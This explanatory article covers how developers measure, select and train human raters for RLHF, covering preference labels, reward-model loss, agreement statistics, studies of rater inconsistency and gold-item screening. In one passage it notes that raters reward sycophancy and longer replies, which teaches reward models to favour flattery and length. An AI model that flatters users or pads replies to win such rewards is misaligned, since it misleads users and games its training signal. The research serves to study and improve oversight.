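# Identifying and training reliable human raters for AI trained on human feedback

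## Why does it matter who rates an AI model's outputs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers of chatbots and other language models use it for qualities they cannot define with a rule, such as whether a reply is helpful or tactful. A person reads two replies to the same request and records which is better. The developer collects many thousands of these comparisons and adjusts the model until it tends to write the kind of reply that people pick.

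A rater is anyone who judges model outputs for training or evaluation. Most raters for the best-known models are paid. They differ in how carefully they read and how well they know the subject, and some guess. Developers want to know which raters to rely on, but they use raters mainly where they have no answer key, so they can't simply check the ratings against correct answers.

### From a preference label to a trained model

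In his textbook, the RLHF Book, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert divides the method into three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, collects people's preferences and trains a reward model on them, then uses the reward model to improve the language model.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the model writes two replies. Reply A is long and confident and recommends chlorine bleach, which damages wool. Reply B is two sentences long and recommends blotting with cold water and a little mild detergent. A rater compares them and produces a preference label, which records the reply the rater judged better. A rater who knows about wool picks B, but one who doesn't may well pick A because it looks more thorough.

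Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one output over another. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used in early work. Anthropic, like others, then kept only which output the rater preferred. Both outputs may be wrong, and the label records only that one is better than the other.

The reward model learns from these labels to give any output a score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output is preferred. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies, then

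$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training consists of moving the scores until the formula fits the labels. Each label adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, a rater who picks B adds a penalty of 0.31 and a rater who picks A adds 1.31. The developer minimizes the average penalty (the "loss") over all $N$ labels:

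$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(\text{chosen}_i \text{ preferred to rejected}_i)$$

In the last step, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters never see most of these replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and scores an output by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since this training began. It fits those scores to the labels with the same formula. With either method, developers collect labels repeatedly, because labels help most when they compare outputs of the model in training or a close relative. Lambert gives the example of Llama 2, whose developers went through 14 stages of data collection.

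Look again at the loss. Nothing in it identifies the rater. Every label has the weight $1/N$, whether it came from a textile conservator or from someone clicking through the queue with the television on. One consequence is that influence goes by volume: a rater who gets through 500 comparisons while a careful colleague completes 50 has ten times the colleague's say in the reward model. (A developer can replace the equal weights with reliability weights, numbers that set how much each rater's judgments count.)

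How much harm a bad label does depends on the kind of error behind it. Suppose attentive raters would pick reply B over reply A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. If three in ten labels come from people who click at random, B's share falls to about 77%, and the score difference that best fits the labels falls to about 1.2. The reward model still ranks B higher, and collecting more labels makes that ranking more secure. If those three in ten labels instead come from people who always pick the longer reply, and A is longer, B's share falls to 62% and the score difference to less than 0.5. Once such people supply more than about 43% of the labels, the reward model ranks A above B, and collecting more labels from the same pool of raters makes the wrong ranking more secure.

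A reward model that has learned to give longer replies higher scores will also do so for requests that no rater has seen. Lambert lists a preference for long answers as one of several common biases in preference data. Another is sycophancy, where raters reward a reply for flattering the user or agreeing with the user's stated beliefs. In a third, the opening of a reply counts for far more than the rest of it.

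### What people still rate in 2026

Developers no longer rely on people to rate every output. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as the usual fields for training on automatic checks. In other fields, a language model can replace the human rater. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs by a list of written principles, as a prominent example. In a newer approach, a language model checks each item in a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for quality. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preference labels are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

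Lambert says it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. Some of it clearly comes from people. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a developer's published account of how it trained and tested a model), Anthropic states that paid workers help improve its models "through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 for preference data small. In such a contract, the data arrives in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. No developer of an open model has yet released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, so outsiders know little about how companies choose and check their raters.

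Substitutes for human ratings also depend on human judgment, because somebody has to write the principles or decide that an AI's verdicts are good enough to train on. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement", and they test whether people add anything that a strong model lacks. They gave 416 raters 3,957 safety-related questions with known answers, drawn from tasks where both people and models make mistakes. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. On 12.7% of the questions, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong. Human ratings therefore contain information that the model's answers do not, but the methods that Shi and colleagues tried for deciding when to trust the people added almost nothing on average.

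### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

"Reliable" can mean at least three things, and people who write about raters often switch between them without saying so. Agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. Self-consistency is how often one rater repeats a judgment when shown the same or an equivalent item again. Accuracy is how often a rater's judgment matches a correct answer, where one exists.

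Raters can be consistent and agree with each other without being accurate. In an invented example, three raters compare twenty pairs of replies to household questions, and exactly one reply in each pair is right. The longer reply is right in ten pairs and the shorter one in the other ten. Ana and Ben always pick the longer reply, so they agree on every pair and would make the same choices again next week, but each is right only half the time. Carla reads both replies and picks the right one in eighteen pairs. If one of Carla's two mistakes falls on each kind of pair, Carla agrees with Ana and Ben on only ten pairs. A manager who kept the raters with the highest agreement would therefore drop Carla, the most accurate of the three.

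Low agreement or self-consistency is more informative about accuracy than high, because it limits how accurate raters can be. When two raters disagree about which of two replies is correct, one of them must be wrong, so a pair who agree on 70% of items cannot average more than 85% accuracy. Similarly, a rater who repeats the same choice on 80% of items cannot be right more than 90% of the time over the two showings. High figures don't guarantee any minimum accuracy, as Ana's example shows. For many requests, such as one for a wedding toast, there is no correct reply, so agreement and self-consistency are the only things to measure.

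Agreement has a further complication, because people agree by luck too. Say two raters each look at the same 100 replies and mark 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe. If they placed those marks at random, both would say "safe" on 81% of replies (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "unsafe" on 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time without reading a word. An observed agreement of 86% is then unimpressive. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the available room above chance the raters have covered:

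$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For these two raters, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If the same two raters had instead compared pairs of outputs, each choosing the left-hand one half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa corrects only for chance, so Ana and Ben, who share a preference for long replies, still have a kappa of 1.

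### Where the questions come from

The idea that AI developers should study their raters, and perhaps select and train them, goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay from OpenAI (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell argued that developers who want to train AI to do what people want have to find out how well people answer questions about what they want. Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person, the "judge", decides which was more truthful. They described as an intuition their view that debate would amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A good enough judge would reach better answers than they could have reached alone, while a weak one would teach the systems to exploit the weakness.

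"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" poses several questions that apply to any training on human judgments: whether we can tell good judges from bad, whether the ability carries over from one subject to another, and whether people can learn it. To identify good judges, the paper suggests comparing a person's verdicts with those of other people, of people with more time, or of experts. The hope is for a filter that needs no independent source of truth, but the paper recognizes that without the truth, nobody can tell whether such a filter works. It therefore proposes experimenting on questions where the researcher knows the answer and the rater doesn't, then applying the filter to questions where nobody knows the answer. If skill at judging one subject is a poor predictor of skill at another, tests on checkable questions can't show whether the filter will work on the others. The paper also warns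 that a filter might bias the choice of raters.

Irving and Askell drew hope from research on forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or two. Irving and Askell wondered whether "superjudges" might exist too, and whether to give better judges more weight. The analogy is encouraging but weaker for tasks like rating wedding toasts, because raters never find out whether they were right, as forecasters eventually do.

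One of their informal trials shows that a wrong judgment isn't always the rater's fault. Two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, one arguing honestly and the other lying. The layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In a second debate, on a different question, the layperson could interrupt to ask questions, and everyone who judged it identified the liar.

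Irving also co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), which argues that human judgment enters at every stage of making AI behave as people want, from choosing training data to monitoring deployed systems, and that the psychology of that judgment remains "strikingly under-examined". The paper names five bottlenecks. Better selection or training of raters might plausibly reduce three of them: biased judgment, limited attention and lack of the expertise to verify an answer. The fourth is difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The fifth is that people hold different and contested values, which is not a fault in raters.

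The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists some of these problems as research questions in its *Cognitive Science* agenda. Under the heading "Systematic human error", the agenda describes raters who know less than the model they are rating, such as people who must judge code but can't tell from reading it whether it will run. The institute asks whether raters should discuss an output before they rate it, and whether giving them more time to reflect is worth getting fewer labels. It also asks whether training should give less weight to judgments that raters themselves are unsure of, or to "less calibrated individuals", people whose stated confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. These questions rest on the institute's stated assumption that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. That assumption is reasonable for code but doubtful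 for much of what raters compare, and in those cases a developer who gives some raters less weight may discard their opinions along with their errors.

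## How much do raters differ?

Two raters who must choose between the same two replies usually agree about 60% to 80% of the time. Far fewer studies have checked whether one rater makes the same choice twice, and their results suggest that people agree with themselves only a little more often than with each other. Both rates depend heavily on the task, so a difference between two studies may have little to do with the raters.

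### Agreement between raters

The early RLHF papers set expectations for agreement, with reported rates from about 63% to 77%. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), raters comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported 73% agreement among the raters who supplied its training data and 77% among a second group who supplied none. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported only about 63% agreement between raters and researchers.

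When raters must choose between two replies, agreement of 63% to 77% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.26 to 0.54. The OpenAI researchers, who had designed the summary task, disagreed with each other about as often as other raters did, so careless contractors can't fully explain the disagreement.

Reported agreement rates from 2025 and 2026 range from 40% to 99.5%, mostly because researchers ask raters for different things. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, is the closest match to the older studies and reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of models' social intelligence, three raters each chose one of four labels for every item. All three agreed on only 39% of items, but random choices would have produced just 6%. Pairs of raters agreed about 57% of the time, against 25% by chance.

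Ties affect measured agreement as much as the number of options does. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people judged 150 comparisons of AI-generated research ideas and gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time. Agreement rises to 90% if only opposite choices count as disagreement, because in most mismatches one rater preferred an idea and another chose a tie.

Chance agreement is highest when nearly every item gets the same label. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but chance alone would produce the same figure, so their kappa is 0. Both raters thought the materials looked fine, but we can't tell from this check whether either would have noticed a bad pair.

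Raters agree more when the question is narrow. The six raters in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decided whether a reply showed one particular violation from a rubric. They worked in three pairs, with 30 replies per pair, and agreed 88.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.76). Judging on somebody else's behalf is much harder. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people agreed on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts, but on only 40% when the prompts contained a particular user's requirements. The sample was tiny, and the 40% is uncertain by 43 points either way.

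Some studies report a correlation instead of a percentage. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 replies, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, where 1 is the maximum. Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. It tends to be high when the replies range from excellent to awful, and it doesn't reflect severity, a rater's tendency to score everything lower than others do. It can't be converted into a rate of agreement on close comparisons.

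Agreement depends on the items, even when the task and instructions stay the same. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had fifty people judge each pair of videos of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. At the start of training, when the figure mostly flailed, kappa was about 0.1. By the last round it had reached 0.45, possibly because more pairs now included one clearly better attempt. The higher agreement didn't make the labels more useful. After that last round, figures trained on human labels fell behind figures trained on labels computed from the task's true scoring rule.

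### Why published agreement is often too high

The highest kappas in preference data come from datasets whose developers first removed much of the disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters, with three to five raters on each. It reports a kappa of 0.89, weighted so that a disagreement counts more the further apart the two labels are on the scale. Before calculating it, the developers kept only the three ratings that agreed best on each comparison, then dropped any comparison where those three still differed by more than two points.

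This step raises agreement even when the ratings contain no information. If five people choose between two replies by flipping coins, at least three will always make the same choice, so keeping the three who agree most produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale that Wang and colleagues used and doesn't affect comparisons with only three raters, but it still raises the figure.

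Two earlier datasets in the same series show how much such cleaning can raise measured agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control that included keeping the three raters who agreed most. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 0.843 after filtering and 0.878 after also excluding ties. Such cleaning may well make better training data, but measuring how much raters differ requires the figures from before it.

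Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets, including those that the published versions leave out. Agreement on preferences, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each reply, and 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people rated each of about 10,000 pairs. In 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, raters preferred opposite replies, at least one of them strongly. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these splits to taste or unclear requests, and a minority to mistakes.

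Raters may also pick up habits from whoever manages them. Wang and colleagues hired the contractor Scale AI for comparisons in English and in programming, and Translated for other languages. Scale AI's raters mostly said that one reply was clearly better, while Translated's raters gave hedged judgments much more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters, deliberately or not, to express clear preferences. They add that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, leaving less difference between the replies.

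### One rater, asked twice

Two raters may disagree because they hold different views, or because each is inconsistent and would answer differently on another day. Telling these apart requires having the same rater judge the same item more than once, and preference datasets seldom include such repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user, directly tested whether raters make the same choice twice. Participants compared replies to their own past questions to ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%. They chose the same reply 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

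Lack of expertise can't explain these reversals, since users know best which answer to their own question they would like to receive. But with only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Because of this gap, the researchers still trained and tested their reward model on the strong preferences alone.

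Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the broadest case that raters are inconsistent. They argue that RLHF relies on people having an opinion on the questions they answer, an assumption that survey researchers have doubted since the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, answered almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two existing datasets.

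In PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), about 1,500 people chatted with language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated each of 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Neither dataset contains planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-duplicate prompts. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms.

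A pair counted as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts between such scores. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage measures self-consistency alone. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge that in four of the seven pairs, one prompt deserves a higher harm rating than the other. A rater who scored that prompt 20 points higher was right to do so, but still counts as inconsistent.

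In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and people may reasonably give different replies different scores. The rate also depends on which pairs are included. When Ghafouri and colleagues applied the same threshold to a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% counted as inconsistent. PRISM's participants scored several models' replies to the same opening message, so many of those pairs may compare different replies to one prompt. I would not use either 19.9% or 54.9% to estimate how often people contradict themselves, because both figures depend on how the pairs were matched.

 

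The most direct evidence comes from 44 pairs in which one person scored the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand into four groups:

- They labeled 25 "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
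- Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people assemble on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who could have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the next.
- Four were "measurement artifacts", such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message. The same rater gave it 1 on the other occasion.
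- In the last case, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

These examples don't show how common such lapses are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 for being inconsistent. The cases also overlap, because three scores for one greeting make three pairs. PRISM's participants often saw several replies side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other replies shown with it. Finally, the researchers sorted the pairs by their own opinion of which content could support a preference, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 pairs with generic content as non-attitudes.

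### Reworded prompts

For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether wording alone changes a rating. They judged that three of the seven prompt pairs make the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions of a request within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

The most extreme case involved two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0. Across all raters, the first averaged 80 and the second 65, so much of the shift was in one direction. The first version mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximizing power output, and a reader might reasonably find the first more alarming. If the raters did too, they were responding to a difference that the researchers had dismissed.

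A pair of questions about finding security weaknesses in an app is better evidence that some raters are inconsistent. 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but some scored the first higher and others the second, so the averages were nearly the same (48 and 49). Only 5% of raters differed by that much on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which nearly everyone scored close to zero.

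On the four pairs where one prompt was meant to be worse, 8% of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and seven pairs are too few to show how people respond to rewording in general.

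### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random slips don't cancel out, because inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also gave milder harm ratings. The less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which involves no repeated or reworded prompts. Three language models first sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

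$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

A value of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. A rater with a lower value counts as more consistent.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues designed their collection to run from benign to dangerous. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about children a 90, while another gives 10 to a question about school records and 90 to a request for help with grooming. The formula scores the first rater as more consistent, although the second has done the job better. So the 13-point gap may exist partly because people who condemn whole subjects give higher ratings, which would be no reason to trust them more.

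Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, the majority harm label changed for 17 prompts, or 11.3%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the label for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to combine both sets of changes, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but a developer who removes the inconsistent raters would see only the 17 changes from the first comparison.

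Even the 11.3% figure needs to be compared with the share of labels that would flip if one dropped a random half of the raters, which the paper doesn't report. Li and colleagues chose their prompts to include many borderline cases, where a small change in the panel can reverse the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters improves a reward model.

They also tested whether a developer could spot inconsistent raters in advance. Age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures hardly predicted inconsistency. Raters' inconsistency scores formed a continuous spread rather than separate careful and careless groups. The analysis included only 97 raters, so it could have missed small effects. Still, the results don't support recruiting by background, and developers who want to screen raters have to look at the ratings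 themselves.

### How much belongs to the rater, the item and the task?

Inconsistency may come from the question as well as from the rater. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the two by changing the question format. Thirty-three graduate students rated 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, with two students on each conversation. In one format, they scored each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and chose the better one or neither. Each student rated the same conversations in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

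Raters agreed about as often when choosing between responses as when scoring them here, although developers often assume that choosing is easier. They made the same choice 59% of the time (kappa 0.40), and their separate scores implied the same choice 54% of the time (kappa 0.38). More surprisingly, a rater's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores in 60% of cases (kappa 0.50), about as often as two raters agreed with each other in the same format.

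Dsouza and Kovatchev then looked for conversations that raters disagreed on regardless of format. They called an item ambiguous when two raters' answers were at least three steps apart on a five-step scale, which happened for about 10% of scores and 13% of choices. The ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 25%, compared with the little over 10% expected if the lists were unrelated. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item.

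That conclusion may go too far. Nobody in the study repeated the same format, so some of the mismatch between formats could be ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people did not repeat their preference in about a third of cases, even though the format stayed the same. With two raters per item, a single mistake can also put an item on one list and leave it off the other.

Generalizability theory is a method for dividing up such differences properly. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests. It treats each score as a sum of parts and estimates how much of the total variance comes from each part. For several raters who score the same replies,

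$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$$

The first part is real difference between replies, as far as the raters see it. The second is difference in severity between raters. The rest covers everything particular to one rater's score for one reply. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 10:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
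|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reply B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reply C | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Reply D | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

We first calculate the rest, which is the variance that the reply and rater averages don't explain. Reply A scores 2 below the overall average of 6, and Rater 1 scores 2 above it, so we would expect Rater 1 to give Reply A a 6. The actual score is 8, which leaves 2 unexplained. The squares of all twelve leftovers add up to 24. Dividing by 6, the number of leftovers that can vary freely once the averages are fixed, gives a variance of 4.

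The four reply averages have a variance of 3.33, but some of that is leftover noise that survives averaging. With three raters, a third of the 4 survives, so the variance between replies is 3.33 − 1.33, or 2. In the same way, the rater averages have a variance of 4, of which a quarter of the leftover variance accounts for 1, leaving 3. The total is 9, of which the replies contribute 22%, the raters' severity 33%, and the rest 44%. (A real study would need far more than four replies and three raters for stable estimates.)

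These numbers help a developer decide how many raters to hire. When the same raters score every reply, severity doesn't affect the ranking, because it moves all the replies together. The reliability of a ranking based on the average of $n$ raters is then

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/n}$$

In the example, reliability is 0.33 with one rater, 0.60 with three and 0.80 with eight. A high value means another panel from the same pool would probably produce a similar ranking, though not necessarily a correct one.

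A single round of scores isn't enough to tell how much of the remaining variance is lasting taste and how much is momentary error. Rater 1 may consistently prefer Reply A, or may have clicked carelessly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that separating the two requires the same rater to score the same reply more than once. Suppose repeats showed that 3 of the 4 points of variance were momentary error and 1 was lasting taste. Asking the same three raters twice would then raise the reliability from 0.60 to 0.71. If the proportions were reversed, it would rise only to 0.63, because asking a rater again doesn't average out their taste. Six ratings from six different people would give 0.75 in both cases.

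Education researchers can also include the task as a source of variance. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had 30 students of Chinese each write two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven language models each scored all 120 texts, so the researchers could separate differences between students from differences between tasks and raters. The people's scores were more reliable overall than the models', but two people provide only a rough estimate of how much human raters vary.

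No preference dataset described here has the full design, in which the same raters judge the same items repeatedly in more than one format. PluriHarms offers a partial answer because everyone rated every prompt. Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts, such as the type of harm, explained 27% of the variance in harm ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. Raters could still have differed widely, since two people of the same age, education and politics can rate very differently.

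Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analyzed inconsistency. About half of the variance in their measure was between harm themes, and only 11% was between raters. Part of the themes' share probably reflects how widely the prompts within each theme differed. The remaining 37% includes variation from raters who were consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another, which a single reliability score for each rater would miss.

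## How are raters tested when some answers are known?

The usual way to find good raters is to test people on gold items, which are questions whose right answers the developer already knows. A method that works without known answers is worth using only if it does better or costs less.

### The usual checks

Many developers require applicants to pass a qualification test, in which they judge a set of gold items. The question about red wine on a wool carpet would make a good gold item once a textile conservator has confirmed the answer. Developers also hide gold items in the ordinary work to catch raters who pass the test and then stop trying.

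Attention checks are simpler because they include the correct answer. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), participants labeled posts about well-being in bundles of 30. Three items in each bundle were instructions to select a particular label, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. Someone choosing at random among five labels would pass this check about 10% of the time, or half the time if there were two labels. Attention checks detect people who aren't reading, but not careful readers who lack the knowledge the task requires.

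Repeated items measure self-consistency and need no answer key. Swapping the two outputs the second time helps, because a rater who always clicks on the left will then contradict their first answer. Most projects combine several checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some comparisons and also discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior.

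Finally, developers compare raters' choices with those of their own researchers. This works even for wedding toasts, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy.

### Screening procedures that developers have published

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI left quality control to the contractor Scale AI, which sometimes checked labels against a small number of gold labels from the researchers. Afterward, OpenAI found that raters choosing among four texts had agreed with the researchers' choice only 38% to 44% of the time.

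OpenAI supervised raters much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The process had four steps:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters and then wrote instructions for everyone else.
2. New raters took paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who met a minimum for speed and for agreement with them.
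3. During the main work, 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see how often raters agreed with each other.
4. The researchers occasionally did the task again to measure each rater's agreement with them, and they fired the weakest raters.

Raters also marked how confident they were in each choice. For each rater, the researchers found the confidence level at which the rater's choices matched the researchers' own 80% of the time. They used only labels above that level to decide which reward model was best. To check whether raters' standards were shifting, they included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a model's summary and one written by a person. The rate at which raters preferred each stayed roughly constant.

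Stiennon and colleagues also tried training their reward model without the labels of raters who agreed with them less often, but the model didn't improve. They had already fired the worst raters by then, so this result doesn't mean screening is useless.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is more specific about who got the job. Candidates came from the freelancing site Upwork or from Scale AI, and the researchers judged them on four things:

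- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings (cut-off 75%)
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model outputs (cut-off 75%)
- how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts, as scored by the researchers (cut-off 6 out of 7)
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about.

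The cut-offs were "soft", and the researchers made the final selection subjectively. A 75% cut-off can reject people who do the job about as well as the researchers. In the earlier summary project, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A person who agreed with them at that rate would have a 46% chance of failing a 20-item test with a pass mark of 15. The tasks differed, so the 73% and 75% figures aren't strictly comparable.

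The best recent descriptions of screening come from papers that present a dataset or test. In *UniSRM* (2026), a project on judging synthetic speech, raters first had to pass a short test with gold items. The developers then excluded raters who kept failing gold items, worked implausibly fast or always picked the left-hand clip. Qualified raters redid the excluded raters' work. The developers also kept a pair only if the majority of raters agreed with Google's Gemini model. This removes some of Gemini's mistakes, but also every pair where the raters were right and Gemini was wrong.

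*Omni-Reward* (2025), a test for reward models that handle text, images and other media, relied on a small group of PhD students. It discarded 38% of the samples, 15% because the students couldn't agree on the better output and the rest because the stated criteria were too vague or too specific. This kind of screening selects samples as much as raters, and the samples that remain are easier than the original set.

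### How many gold items does a test need?

Most tests are too short to measure a rater's accuracy well. If a rater's true accuracy is $a$ and the test has $n$ gold items, then the score will fall within about this distance of $a$ 95% of the time:

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the margin is 18 percentage points with 20 items and 5.5 points with 200. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between 58% and 92%, and a score of 160 out of 200 with one between 74% and 85%. These ranges are Wilson intervals, which use a version of the formula that works better for small samples.

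Suppose the pass mark is 75%. The table gives the chance of passing for raters who choose between two outputs:

| True accuracy | Passes with 15 of 20 | Passes with 150 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 42% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |

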